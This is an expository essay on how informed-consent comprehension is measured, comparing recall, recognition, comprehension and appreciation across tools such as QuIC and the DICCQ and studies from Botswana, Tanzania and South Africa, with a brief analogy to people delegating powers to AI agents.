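# Measuring whether consenting people grasp consequences rather than merely recalling facts

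## What consent is meant to secure and what a comprehension test claims

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement, given with an adequate understanding of the relevant facts, to let someone else intervene in their body or life. This definition, which is close to the one in Malek's encyclopedia article *Informed Consent*, mainly covers agreeing to medical treatment and agreeing to take part in medical research. A signature shows that a person agreed, but not what they understood. To find that out, doctors or researchers have to ask questions, and what they learn depends heavily on which questions they ask.

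Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "This drug may damage your kidneys," and explains that any damage would build up with each dose and would not heal. If she can repeat the warning word for word, that doesn't show that she will remember it in a week, or that she could use it, for instance by mentioning the drug when another doctor proposes a second one that is also hard on the kidneys. Nor does it show that she believes the warning applies to her own kidneys, sees that a year of small losses adds up to a large one, or knows that stopping the drug would halt the damage without repairing it. She may do some of these without the others. Some patients will remember the warning for years and never apply it to themselves, while others will forget the details within days but still keep every blood-test appointment because they understood that they could lose something permanently.

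### The elements of consent

Bioethicists commonly break informed consent into five parts. Beauchamp and Faden's encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* (1995) lists them as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself.

Competence, which many writers call capacity, is the ability to make a particular decision. Many legal systems presume that adults have it. A patient may be competent to make one decision but not another. In Malek's example, a patient has the capacity to agree to an intravenous drip but not to invasive surgery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, most theorists require four abilities: expressing a choice, understanding, appreciation and reasoning. These abilities come in degrees, but a hospital has to judge a patient either competent or not, because someone must have the final say.

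Disclosure is what the doctor or researcher tells the person. Nobody can disclose everything, so the law needs a standard, which might be what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable person would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know. The UK Supreme Court rejected the professional standard in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery was diabetic and faced a risk of around 9–10% that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. Her doctor's policy was not to mention this risk, because patients who heard of it would ask for a caesarean. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would. The judges added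 that percentages alone cannot settle whether a risk is material, because its significance also depends on things like the effect it would have on the patient's life. The legal test for disclosure therefore already takes account of what a risk would mean for the individual patient.

When a doctor discloses information, the patient's part is to understand it. Malek writes that the person must "internalize" the information, and that formal assessment of this is rare. A doctor may simply ask whether the patient understands or has any questions.

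Voluntariness means freedom from coercion, which is a threat of harm made to get compliance, and from undue influence, such as an excessive reward. The last element is permission. Beauchamp and Faden do not count a patient's silence after a disclosure as consent, because the patient has to authorize the intervention and understand that she is doing so.

They also distinguish two senses of informed consent. The first is autonomous authorization, in which a person with substantial understanding, and substantially free of control by others, intentionally authorizes a professional to do something. The second is approval that satisfies an institution's rules. A thoughtful fifteen-year-old may give the first kind of consent but be too young to give the second, while an adult who signs a form without reading it may give only the second. A hospital may use a comprehension quiz to find out what the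 patient understands, or may file it with the signature as further proof that it followed procedure, and the completed sheet looks the same in both cases.

How much a comprehension test needs to measure depends on what consent is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives seven main justifications: protection, autonomy, the prevention of abuse, trust, self-ownership, non-domination and personal integrity. If the aim is to protect people from outcomes they would not have chosen, they need to grasp how those outcomes would affect them. If the aim is mainly to stop doctors from deceiving or coercing patients, an honest and clear explanation may achieve most of it. Some philosophers dispute whether valid consent requires understanding at all.

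### Treatment and research

Consent to treatment and consent to research have separate histories. In the United States, the courts developed the rules on consent to treatment. Malek traces the need for a patient's agreement to *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914) and the doctor's duty to inform to *Salgo v. Leland Stanford, Jr. University Board of Trustees* (1957). The rules on consent to research came from abuses by researchers. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 was a response to Nazi medical experiments, and later American rules were at least partly a response to cases such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers followed untreated syphilis in poor African American men from 1932 to 1972 without their knowledge or consent.

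Consent to treatment and consent to research also differ in what the person has to understand. The *Belmont Report* (1979), a US national commission's statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, distinguishes medical practice, which aims solely at the well-being of the individual patient, from research, which aims to test a hypothesis and add to general knowledge. A trial participant therefore also has to understand that some of what the researchers do serves the study and not the participant's health. The commission suggested that disclosure in research should meet the standard of a "reasonable volunteer", who takes on risks without needing to and may want to know considerably more about them than a patient seeking necessary care.

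Spoken agreement is generally enough for low-risk treatment, while research almost always requires a signed form. The US rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) require the form to cover the study's purpose, expected duration and procedures, the foreseeable risks, the benefits, the alternatives, the right to leave without penalty and several other items. The form must also help people understand why they might or might not want to take part, and not "merely provide lists of isolated facts". This matters for measurement because a quiz with one question per item on the form turns the material back into such a list.

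Several authorities require doctors or researchers to check understanding. *Decision making and consent*, guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, says they must check whether patients have understood. *Protection of Subjects and Informed Consent*, a chapter of the EU's regulation on clinical trials, requires a member of the research team to interview each participant, at which point "it shall be verified that the subject has understood the information." Neither the EU provision nor the British paragraph on checking specifies a method. The *Belmont Report* makes investigators responsible for ascertaining that subjects have understood, a duty that increases with the seriousness of the risks, and adds that oral or written tests may sometimes be suitable. It does not specify what such a test should contain or what score would be good enough.

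### Recall, recognition, comprehension and appreciation

Bossert and Strech (2017), in *An integrated conceptual framework for evaluating and improving 'understanding' in informed consent*, argue that research on consent has no agreed definition of "understanding", which makes its results hard to compare. Using narrower terms than "understanding" helps with this problem.

*Recall* is producing a disclosed fact from memory without seeing or hearing it again. "Which organs can this drug harm?" is a recall question. *Recognition* is identifying a disclosed fact when it is presented again, as in a true-false or multiple-choice question: "This drug can harm (a) the lungs, (b) the kidneys, (c) the eyes." Teaching material from JoVE illustrates the difference with essay and multiple-choice exams. Recognition is usually easier because the right answer is already on the page.

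*Comprehension* is being able to say what a fact means and apply it to a new case. A vignette, a short invented case, can test it: "A man on this drug feels well and has skipped his last three kidney tests. What could go wrong?" Bossert and Strech use the word more loosely to mean understanding in general, and their "objective understanding" is correct knowledge of certain facts after reading the consent documents. The looser sense doesn't distinguish a patient who can only repeat a warning from one who can use it.

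*Appreciation* is accepting that the disclosed facts apply to oneself and seeing what they mean for one's own life. A person can remember and understand the facts without appreciating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a confused elderly woman with gangrenous feet who would have passed a test of recall, because she could tell her surgeons that they wanted to amputate and that they believed she might die otherwise. She also talked about what she would do once her feet had healed.

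All four differ from *perceived understanding*, which is how well people say they understood. Asking "Do you understand?" measures only perceived understanding. The question can still be worth asking, because a reader who reports being confused has often found a badly written passage, but a confident yes is weak evidence about any of the four.

The last two questions about the kidney patient concern how a consequence unfolds over time. *Compounding* is growth or risk in which each step builds on the ones before it, so the total exceeds a straight-line estimate. People can also miss the simpler case, in which damage adds up without compounding. *Irreversibility* is the degree to which a decision cannot be undone, or can be undone only with increasing difficulty. A consent form can state either as a fact ("the damage may be permanent"), and a quiz can include a question about that fact. A correct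 answer shows that the patient remembers or recognizes the word, but not whether she has thought about living with reduced kidney function at seventy. *Grasp* is an umbrella word for everything beyond memory that a consent test might look for.

### Validity and reliability

In educational and psychological testing, *reliability* means that a test gives much the same result when someone repeats it under similar conditions or when a different person scores the answers. *Validity* is, as the psychologist Truman Kelley put it in 1927, "whether a test really measures what it purports to measure", a line reproduced in *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*.

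The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint guidance of three American professional bodies, define validity in their opening chapter as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. Shepard (2016) calls this the consensus definition. Under this modern definition, a test is not valid or invalid in itself, and someone who interprets the same scores in two ways needs evidence for each interpretation.

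A patient takes a ten-question true-false quiz on the kidney drug and scores nine both today and next week. Any two nurses marking her paper will reach the same total. By these measures the quiz is highly reliable. The clinic would probably be right to conclude that she can recognize most of the statements on the form. To conclude that she knows what the drug may do to her life, it needs further evidence, which repeating the quiz cannot provide. Reliability is much easier to demonstrate than validity because it takes only a second sitting or a second marker, whereas validity takes an argument about what the score means and evidence from outside the quiz.

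Anyone who treats a score as proof of informed consent is making four claims. The first is that the answers reflect what the person knows rather than lucky guesses or hints in the wording. The second is that the questions cover the consequences that matter for this decision rather than the ones that are easy to mark. The third is that answering them requires the kind of understanding the clinic says it has found. The fourth is that the clinic can justify its cut-off, the score below which it treats a person as not having understood, at eight out of ten and not at six. The cut-off is partly a moral choice, because a high one will turn away people who are entitled to decide for themselves and a low one will let through people who do not know what they are agreeing to.

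### Delegating to a person or a machine

Some consent hands over the power to make later decisions. *Delegation* is giving a task or a power to someone or something else, and the person who gives it is the *principal*. Patients delegate when they name a relative to decide for them if they lose capacity. Bioethicists are wary of open-ended delegation, in which a patient agrees in advance to whatever the doctor thinks best. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* calls the question of which decisions patients may delegate "complex and under-explored". An *AI agent* is an AI system that acts for a principal, for example by sending email, buying things or changing files.

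A principal who sets up such an agent may read on a screen that it "can send messages and make payments from your account", and press a button to allow it. She could pass a recognition test on that sentence a minute later. Passing would not show whether she will remember in a month that the permission still stands, can work out what the agent might do with a false invoice, believes that the money at risk is her own, sees how a small early error could affect everything the agent does afterwards, or knows which of its actions nobody could undo. These are the kidney patient's five questions in a new setting. Delegation adds a further difficulty because the principal agrees to actions that nobody has yet listed, unlike a patient whose surgeon can describe the operation beforehand. A test that covers only the disclosed statements will therefore miss much of what she has authorized.

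## Recall and recognition: what consent quizzes score

Many consent tests in medical research use true-or-false statements or multiple-choice questions. Researchers most often use the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire (QuIC), which Steven Joffe and colleagues published in 2001 for patients who had recently joined a cancer trial. Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026) reviewed 148 studies in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*; sixteen used QuIC and thirteen more used a modified version. Much of what researchers know about trial participants' understanding therefore depends on what a QuIC score means.

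### How QuIC turns answers into a score

The content of QuIC comes from the American rules on what a consent form must cover. *Informed consent in oncology clinical trials* (Schumacher, Sikov and colleagues, 2017) lists these as eight basic elements. Joffe's team derived thirteen domains from these elements. For example, the single element covering purpose and procedures became several domains, including the purpose of the research, its duration and its experimental nature.

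Part A of the questionnaire has 20 statements about the trial, and the participant marks each one "agree", "disagree" or "unsure". A correct answer earns 100 points, a wrong one 0 and "unsure" 50. The researcher averages the points by domain to get a final score between 0 and 100 (Atal, Dunne and colleagues, 2018, *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants' experiences*).

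Averaging by domain keeps a topic with many statements from outweighing a topic with one. In *Participants' understanding of a randomized controlled trial (RCT) through informed consent procedures*, Shiono and colleagues (2014) adapted QuIC for J-START, a Japanese trial of ultrasound screening for breast cancer. Their version has three statements about the purpose of the research and one about its experimental nature. A woman who gets the three purpose statements right and the other wrong scores 75 when averaged across the four statements, but 50 when averaged across the two domains.

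Someone who knows nothing about the trial can expect to score 50, whether he guesses or marks "unsure" for every question. Picking among the three answers at random averages 50, because (100 + 50 + 0) / 3 = 50, and so does tossing a coin between "agree" and "disagree". The average in Joffe's survey was 77.8, which is about 56% of the way from 50 to a perfect score of 100.

A patient can do better than guessing on a consent quiz by agreeing with every statement. Schumacher and colleagues gave 50 cancer patients in Rhode Island the 14 statements that apply to every kind of trial, omitting six that apply only to certain phases. The right answer is "agree" for nine of the 14 and "disagree" for five. If every statement counts equally, a patient who agrees with all of them scores 900 / 14, or 64.3 points, though averaging by domain would change this figure somewhat. The patients averaged 76.9,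 about a third of the way from 64.3 to 100. The few who had not finished high school averaged 64.3, the score a patient would get by agreeing with everything. There were at most five of them, and there is no evidence that they answered this way, but nobody could tell from the score whether they had.

Test designers include statements to which the right answer is "disagree" to counter this habit of agreeing. In Joffe's survey, positively worded statements averaged 85.0 points and negatively worded ones 68.3. Some of that gap may come from people who lean towards "agree" when in doubt, and some may arise because the negatively worded statements cover harder matters, such as whether the treatment is standard or experimental. Each fact appears in QuIC in only one wording, so the two explanations cannot be separated. To separate them, a researcher would need to create a second version with the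 wording reversed and give each version to half of the participants.

An average score can also hide a mistake that most people make. In J-START, the women averaged 78.2 on Part A, but only 14.6% of them correctly disagreed with the statement "All tests in J-START are standardized". The wording may be partly responsible, at least in English translation, because a woman who took "standardized" to mean that every clinic carries out the tests in the same way had good reason to agree.

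Part B of QuIC measures perceived understanding. The participant rates how well she understood 14 aspects of the trial, from 1 ("I didn't understand this at all") to 5 ("I understood this very well"). The researcher takes the mean, subtracts 1 and multiplies by 25, which gives a score from 0 to 100. Atal and colleagues gave both parts to 15 pregnant women in a diabetes trial in Galway, who averaged 72.4 on Part A and 91.7 on Part B. The real gap is probably larger than 19 points, because the two scales have different starting points. A woman who knew nothing and said so would score 50 on Part A and 0 on Part B. If 50 is treated as zero, the Galway average on Part A becomes about 45 out of 100.

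### What the validation of QuIC established

Joffe's team sent the questionnaire to 287 patients, and 207 (72%) answered. The researchers had 17 of them fill it in again to check whether their scores stayed the same. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people rather than noise, was 0.66 for Part A and 0.77 for Part B. Part A falls just short of 0.70, which Faisal and colleagues treat as the minimum for adequate reliability. With only 17 people, though, a rough calculation suggests the true value for Part A could lie anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.85.

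A reliability of 0.66 may be tolerable for comparing the averages of large groups, where individual errors tend to cancel out, but it is a weak basis for judging one patient. Scores in Joffe's survey had a standard deviation of 9.4, so the typical error in a single score is 9.4 × √(1 − 0.66), or about 5.5 points. A patient who scores 72 today could easily score 78 next week without having learned anything. QuIC also has no validated cut-off, as Schumacher and colleagues point out.

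The evidence for validity was mainly that the statements were linked to the regulations and that experts agreed they covered the right topics. Faisal and colleagues list several gaps by current standards: Joffe's team did not use factor analysis to check whether answers cluster into the intended topics, did not test whether scores rise when understanding improves (responsiveness), and had only indirect evidence that scores relate to other measures as they should (construct validity).

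Expert agreement supports a fairly narrow interpretation of the score, namely that a high scorer recognizes most of the points that the regulations require a consent form to mention. But Joffe's respondents received the questionnaire by mail and could have consulted the consent form while answering, so the score may also reflect looking things up.

### Tests that include recall

The Digitised Informed Consent Comprehension Questionnaire (DICCQ) comes from The Gambia, where many trial participants cannot read and some local languages are rarely written. In a private room, a trained interviewer reads the questions aloud from a laptop in the participant's chosen language. The participant answers in words or points to symbols on the screen. Of the questionnaire's 26 questions, nine have yes-or-no answers, ten are multiple choice and seven require verbal recall (Cohen, Byrom and colleagues, 2023,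 *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent*).

Those seven questions test recall, which makes the DICCQ partly different from the QuIC. A participant who knows nothing will get four or five of the nine yes-or-no questions right by guessing, but will almost never guess the answer to a recall question. The other 19 of the 26 questions test recognition, and a single total combines the two abilities, so someone who recognizes every answer but recalls nothing could still score 19. Researchers who want to measure recall should report the seven questions separately.

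The DICCQ's reliability figures are much better than the QuIC's. Its test-retest correlation is 0.94, and its internal consistency (how far people who do well on some questions also do well on the others) is between 0.73 and 0.79, above the usual minimum of 0.70. There is also some sign that better explanations raise scores. Cohen and colleagues describe a Gambian experiment with 311 participants in which those who used a multimedia consent tool scored higher than those who had the usual consent process. The difference was statistically significant on three of the four days of testing, and was last significant on day 21. However, most of the evidence comes from one country, though other researchers have since adapted the questionnaire for rural Kenya.

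The Deaconess Informed Consent Comprehension Test dates from 1996, and its developers tried it on adults entering trials of anti-infective drugs. A rater has to judge the answers, so agreement between raters matters, and their scores had a correlation of 0.84. Test scores also correlated with scores on a standard intelligence test and a standard achievement test. Faisal and colleagues count this as evidence of validity, which is reasonable because people with stronger verbal skills should understand a consent form better. But the same correlation would appear if the test mostly measured how well people express themselves. A patient who understands the risk to her kidneys but struggles to explain it might lose marks.

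### Guessing and second attempts

Many research teams write a quiz for their own trial, often in true-false form. An article in the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials gives the scores expected from guessing alone: 50% on true-false questions, 33% with three options, 25% with four and 20% with five. It adds that consent researchers seem to overlook the difference between recognition and recall.

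If people either know an answer or guess blindly, we can correct for luck by subtracting the chance score from their score and dividing by the difference between a perfect score and the chance score. The same article describes a study in which women answered 20 three-option questions about an HIV vaccine trial. Those who received a simplified text got 83% right, and those who received the standard text got 70%. The correction lowers these scores to about 75% and 55%, which makes both groups look less knowledgeable but widens the gap between them, so the simplified text looks more helpful. The correction ignores the educated guesses that people also make.

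A trial in Botswana provides the fullest record of a true-false quiz in use. It tested whether three years of the drug isoniazid prevents tuberculosis in people with HIV better than six months. Before joining, each volunteer had to get at least 16 of 20 statements right. Anyone who failed discussed the study with a nurse and tried again, and was excluded after a second failure. Nyasani, Mutua and colleagues (2018), in *Reported willingness to participate in a hypothetical HIV vaccine trial*, describe a similar rule for a study in Nairobi, where volunteers could sign only after answering eight of ten questions correctly and had two attempts.

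Both rules set the passing score at 80%, but a person can pass a true-false quiz while knowing well under 80% of the answers. Someone who knows 12 of 20 answers and guesses the other eight will score 16, or 80%, on average. The table gives the chances of passing for people who know different shares of the answers and guess the rest, assuming they learn nothing between attempts.

| Share of answers known | 20 statements, pass at 16: first attempt | 20 statements: within two attempts | 10 statements, pass at 8: first attempt | 10 statements: within two attempts |
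|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 1% | 5% | 11% |
| Half | 38% | 61% | 50% | 75% |
| 60% | 64% | 87% | 69% | 90% |
| 70% | 89% | 99% | 88% | 98% |

Both quizzes reliably screen out people who know nothing, but they are much worse at screening out people who know half the material, particularly when the quiz is short or allows a second attempt.

In *Repeated Assessments of Informed Consent Comprehension among HIV-Infected Participants*, Chaisson, Kass and colleagues (2011) analysed 5,555 quizzes from 1,835 people in the Botswana trial. Eighty per cent passed at the first attempt and nearly all the others at the second. Of the 4,018 people who had agreed to screening, only 25 lost their place by failing twice. Participants who failed the first time had a median score of 15, one short of the pass mark, so a small improvement or a little luck was enough to pass.

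The nurses' explanations presumably helped as well, since many consent researchers have found conversation more effective than better documents. On a true-false quiz, though, telling a volunteer that her answer is wrong also reveals the right one. If she marked "I will know whether I am taking a sugar pill" as true, she can correct her answer without understanding why the researchers keep the pills' identity secret. People who needed a second attempt at enrolment were also more likely to fail later quizzes, which suggests that passing on the second try did not bring all of them up to the others' level.

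Translation caused a more alarming problem. One true statement in the English quiz was that the medicine carried a very small risk of liver damage. After volunteers had taken the trial's quizzes, eight independent translators agreed that the Setswana version meant "This medication will help protect my liver." Chaisson and colleagues corrected the answer key for their analysis, and 54% of those who took the first quiz in Setswana got the statement wrong under the corrected key. Under the original key, volunteers earned a mark for believing that the drug protected their liver and lost one for rejecting that claim. Five of the eight translators also read the Setswana for "sugar pill" as "diabetes pill".

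### When people take the test

In December 2006 the Botswana researchers began giving the same quiz every six months to people already in the trial. Participants who failed stayed in the trial, and nurses went over the material with them again. The pass rate was 80% on the first quiz, 63% on the second, 72% on the third and 76% on the fourth.

The early drop looks like forgetting, although the interval between the first two quizzes varied widely and was about two years for some participants. Chaisson and colleagues suggest that scores later rose because repetition reinforced what participants knew. They also mention survivor bias, because people who understood the trial may have been more likely to stay in it. A third possibility is that participants were learning the answers to these 20 specific statements. Researchers could check this by adding new statements about the same facts to each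 round. If scores on the new statements rose as fast as on the old ones, participants had learned about the trial and not just the quiz answers.

Results for individual statements show how much the meaning of a quiz changes with time. After enrolment, participants became far more likely to know that they had to give urine samples and that staff would test their blood for liver damage, both of which had happened many times by then. They became less likely to say that isoniazid might make them feel nauseated, perhaps because it had not made them feel that way. The odds of a correct answer to "I will have a chest x-ray done" fell to about a tenth of their earlier level, but "no" may have been a sensible answer for someone who had been x-rayed a year earlier.

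Other research teams have tested people at widely varying times. Faisal and colleagues found studies that tested participants immediately, within three days, after one or two weeks, after one or two months, and later still. Many did not specify the timing. Only twelve tested people before they consented, when researchers could still correct a misunderstanding before it affected the decision. In 37 studies, researchers tested people again later to see what they had retained.

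A quiz a few minutes after the explanation can overstate people's understanding, because the words are still fresh. A quiz two months later may understate how well they understood when they consented, since a patient can understand a trial on the day she signs and forget the details afterwards. Late testing is useful for checking whether participants still know that they can leave the trial at any time and what it involves, since they need to know both to use that right sensibly. On the second Botswana quiz, the odds of a correct answer to the statement about refusing to continue were about 40% lower than at enrolment.

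Delay does not always lower scores. Schumacher and colleagues tested their patients an average of 60 days after consent, with wide variation, and found no relation between the delay and the score. With only 50 patients, they could have missed a modest effect. Recognition may also hold up better than recall, because each statement reminds the patient of the fact being tested.

### Quality against convenience

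Faisal and colleagues graded the published evidence for 16 tools with COSMIN, an international set of criteria for health questionnaires. Three tools received a "high" rating, and they measure very different things.

| Tool | Procedure | Time | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuIC | The participant marks 20 statements and rates her own understanding of 14 topics | 7.2 minutes | "Low" or "moderate" |
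| Deaconess test | The participant answers questions and a rater scores the answers | Not given | "Moderate" |
| DICCQ | An interviewer reads out 26 questions | 22.4 minutes | "High" |
| Participatory and Informed Consent tool (PIC) | A researcher scores a recording or transcript of the recruitment discussion | 56 minutes | "High" |
| Process and Quality of Informed Consent tool (P-QIC) | An observer scores how well a consent conversation was conducted | Not given | "High" |

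Of the three top-rated tools, only the DICCQ is a quiz. A researcher using PIC goes by what the recruiter and patient said to judge what the recruiter explained and what the patient seems to have understood. Researchers tested P-QIC on scripted videos with volunteer actors, none of whom was deciding whether to join a trial, so a high rating for P-QIC is little evidence that real participants know anything.

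The review by Faisal and colleagues rates the quality of the evidence for QuIC as "low" in its abstract and table of ratings but "moderate" in its discussion and conclusion. The table is the better guide because it shows the reasons for the rating. QuIC received a clear positive mark for only one of five properties, experts' agreement on its content. Its mark for test-retest reliability was inconsistent, and the other three properties were "indeterminate", which means that researchers had not tested them or had not reported enough. The low rating reflects limited evidence and does not prove that the questionnaire works badly.

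Cohen and colleagues were more generous in their review of electronic and paper consent, which graded each study's methods. Ten studies of comprehension received the top grade for validity, and five of those had used QuIC. The two reviews disagree sharply, mainly because Cohen and colleagues gave studies credit for choosing an established instrument, while Faisal and colleagues examined how well the instruments had been validated. In a paper about consent, "validated questionnaire" can mean either that the questionnaire is established or that there is good evidence of its validity, so readers should check which the writers mean.

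There is still a good case for short quizzes. A patient can complete QuIC in about seven minutes without a trained interviewer, and scoring it requires no judgement. Its statements are general enough to suit many trials, so researchers can compare trials, and the wording is easy to adapt. In a Swedish study of men invited to join a prostate cancer trial, *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not*, the researchers changed the endings of some statements so that men who had declined could answer them too. With PIC, a researcher spends nearly an hour on each recorded discussion. A hospital that could not spend that long on every participant might well end up testing nobody, which Chaisson and colleagues describe as the current standard.

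Short quizzes are also better at finding ignorance than at confirming knowledge. Suppose that 70 out of 100 participants know a fact and the other 30 guess on a true-false question about it. About 85 will answer correctly, 15 of them by luck. The 15 or so who answer wrongly do not know the fact, unless they misread the statement or it was badly translated. Going back over each point a patient gets wrong is therefore a good use of the quiz, though it will miss about half of those who need the conversation. In Botswana, staff learned from such a quiz that about a third of volunteers were wrong about whether they would know if they were taking a placebo, although more than nine in ten knew what the trial was for.

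## Comprehension: using the facts on a new case

Critics often say that consent quizzes test memory rather than understanding. Mbogua, Mebrahtu and colleagues (2012), in *Training trial staff in the use of a mixed method assessment*, write that true-false forms "most likely measure memory only". The argument is that quiz questions repeat sentences from the consent form, that a person can recognize a repeated sentence without understanding it, and that people score lower when they have to explain or apply the same facts.

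Some comprehension quizzes repeat the wording of the consent document. In *Evaluation of the quality of informed consent in a vaccine field trial*, Minnies, Hawkridge and colleagues (2008) gave multiple-choice questions to South African mothers who had just enrolled their babies in tuberculosis research. One of the three options in each question exactly matched the consent document. Other quizzes reverse a sentence or change a word, but they still ask about a fact the participant has just heard.

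People can also give correct answers that they do not understand. In *Toward an Informed Discussion of Informed Consent* (1983), a review of early consent research, Meisel and Roth quote a study of genetic counselling in which "many parents who gave correct answers did not understand them". Some of the parents admitted this. Many sentences in consent forms allow the same problem. For example, someone who has just heard "A computer will randomize you to one of two arms" can mark it true without knowing that chance, not her doctor, will decide her treatment.

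If people also do worse when they explain or apply the facts, a high quiz score is weak evidence of comprehension. Quizzes could still measure more than memory, because someone who understands a trial will usually mark the statements correctly too. But nobody can tell from the score alone whether a person understood the trial or only remembered the facts.

### Scores when people explain or apply the facts

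In 2006 Lindegger and other members of a South African group on vaccine ethics compared four ways of measuring what people understood about HIV vaccine trials. According to aidsmap's *HIV vaccine trials*, they recruited 59 people, most of them potential volunteers, and nearly all had finished high school. They covered seven topics, including placebos, the right to withdraw and the risk of a misleading HIV test, and judged whether each person's understanding was "good enough" for informed consent.

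| Measure | What the participant did | Understanding "good enough" overall |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Rated her own understanding of each topic | 86% |
| Checklist | Marked three true-false statements on each topic | 82% |
| Narrative | Explained each topic as if to a friend | 69% |
| Vignette | Said what would or should happen in an invented case, such as a participant who wants to leave the trial | 67% |

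The same people took all four tests, so differences between groups cannot explain the gap. The answers are more worrying than the percentages. One participant passed the checklist on placebos, then said in the narrative that he or she could not tell a placebo from the vaccine but that it was clear "that both protect". A vaccine can also produce antibodies that make an uninfected person test positive for HIV. Another participant passed the checklist on these false positives but explained such a result as a sign that the woman "was not faithful". Few quiz writers would have anticipated that mistake, and a true-false quiz catches only the mistakes its writer anticipated.

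In *Comparison of Closed-Ended, Open-Ended, and Perceived Informed Consent Comprehension Measures*, MacQueen, Chen and colleagues (2014) ran a randomized comparison with 80 women in Mwanza, Tanzania. A research assistant read each woman a long consent form for an invented trial of a daily pill to prevent HIV. Forty women then judged 39 statements true or false. The other 40 answered open questions while an interviewer noted which of the same 39 points they mentioned. The true-or-false group averaged 32.4 and the open-question group 23.8. Afterwards every woman heard the 39 points again and said how easy each had been to understand. The two groups rated 34.4 and 33.4 points as easy on average, more than either group had scored when tested.

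The gap between how well people think they understand and how well they can explain can be much larger on particular topics. Burgess, Gerber and colleagues, in *An evaluation of informed consent comprehension by adult trial participants* (2019), questioned 46 South Africans who had just agreed to join trials of heart and circulatory treatments. Of these, 80% said they understood the risks well enough, but two raters who read transcripts of their explanations judged that only 17% did. For randomization, the figures were 50% and 13%. The raters' judgments closely matched people's self-reports on whether they understood that taking part was voluntary.

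Afolabi, Rennie and colleagues (2018) tried a version of the Gambian DICCQ on 235 adolescents, young adults and parents in rural Kenya (*An adapted instrument to assess informed consent comprehension among youth and parents*). On each of its seven open questions, fewer than 20% of people in at least one of the three groups answered correctly. Only 13% of the young adults could state the purpose of the study in their own words, but 89% of the same group picked it from a list of possible purposes.

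These comparisons mostly changed the format of the question, from choosing an answer to producing one. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* compares questions that differ in content. Participants got about 90% of eleven factual questions right, but only about 35% of participants correctly answered the single question that required an inference. It made no difference whether they had watched a video or read a form. This comparison is closer to what the critics need, although a single question can be hard for other reasons, such as confusing wording.

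### What open questions demand besides understanding

Most of these results have another explanation. A person answering an open question has to understand the facts, but also remember them without a prompt and put them into words for a stranger. If the critics' complaint is that quizzes depend on memory, open questions are an odd remedy, because they depend on it more.

Forgetting a fact does not show that someone never understood it. Meisel and Roth make this point about a well-known study by Robinson and Merav, who recorded their conversations with 20 heart surgery patients before the operation and interviewed them again four to six months later. Even with prompting, the patients remembered only 42% of what the surgeons had covered. The surgeons believed the patients had understood the explanation when they heard it, and the later interviews do not contradict this.

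Guessing on the closed questions widens the gap. In Tanzania, a woman who knew about 26 of the 39 points and guessed at random on the rest would average 32.4 on the true-false statements. That is two points above the average on the open questions, so guessing alone could account for about three quarters of the difference between the groups. Women who tended to agree with whatever they were told could also have raised the closed scores, since 27 of the 39 statements were true.

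The results for separate topics suggest that memory also played a part. The percentages in this table come from the average scores MacQueen and colleagues report, and the count of open questions excludes follow-up prompts.

| Topic | Points to mention | Open questions | Closed score | Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 6 | 3 | 83% | 63% |
| Procedures | 9 | 1 | 80% | 60% |
| Risks | 8 | 1 | 88% | 68% |
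| Benefits | 8 | 1 | 83% | 45% |
| Confidentiality | 3 | 2 | 80% | 63% |
| Whom to contact | 2 | 1 | 95% | 65% |
| Voluntariness | 3 | 3 | 73% | 80% |

The gap was largest for benefits, where a woman had to list eight points in reply to one question and a few prompts. She may have known that the trial offered free condoms but not thought to mention them. The gap disappeared for voluntariness, which differed from every other topic in two ways, either of which could explain the result. Each point had its own open question, and most of the true-false statements were false, so agreeing with everything would not have helped.

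Shyness is harder to measure, and MacQueen and colleagues acknowledge that cultural or gender norms may have made some women reluctant to speak. Scores on the open questions ranged from 3 to 38, and the woman who scored 3 may have said little even if she understood more. The Kenyan participants had to type their answers or dictate them to staff, which the researchers describe as "off-putting". They took the test two to four weeks after consenting, and more than half of the parents had signed a form that their child brought home, with no staff present. Some of the open questions also tested only memory, such as how long the study would last.

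The score on an open-ended question can also depend on a single word. In the study by Burgess and colleagues, raters judged that 54% of participants understood the trial's side effects but only 17% understood its risks. A patient who can describe side effects must know something about risks, even if she does not connect them with the word "risk".

These problems are serious, but they don't explain everything. The 2006 participants did slightly worse on vignettes than on narratives, even though a vignette supplies the situation and asks about one thing at a time. If the only difficulty were remembering a list, they should have done better on the vignettes.

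In *A mixed-methods assessment of understanding (AoU) tool for AIDS vaccine trials*, Lindegger, Quayle and colleagues (2012) asked 35 adults both closed and open questions about the same four difficult ideas. On the closed questions, the adults scored highest on false-positive tests (0.84 out of 1) and lowest on the need for contraception (0.73). On the open questions the order reversed, with 0.4 for false-positive tests and 0.6 for contraception. A general loss from shyness or poor memory would have lowered both scores without changing their order. If all the closed questions were true-false, correcting for guesses lowers 0.84 to 0.68 and 0.73 to 0.46. Guessing could then explain the whole drop from closed to open questions for contraception, but less than half of the drop for false-positive tests. People seem to recognize the idea of a false positive more easily than they can explain it.

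The researchers also found that, for three of the four ideas, scores on the open questions rose more clearly with years of schooling than scores on the closed questions did. They took their results as evidence that open questions measure understanding better. But, as with the Deaconess test, the link with schooling may reflect skill at self-expression as much as understanding.

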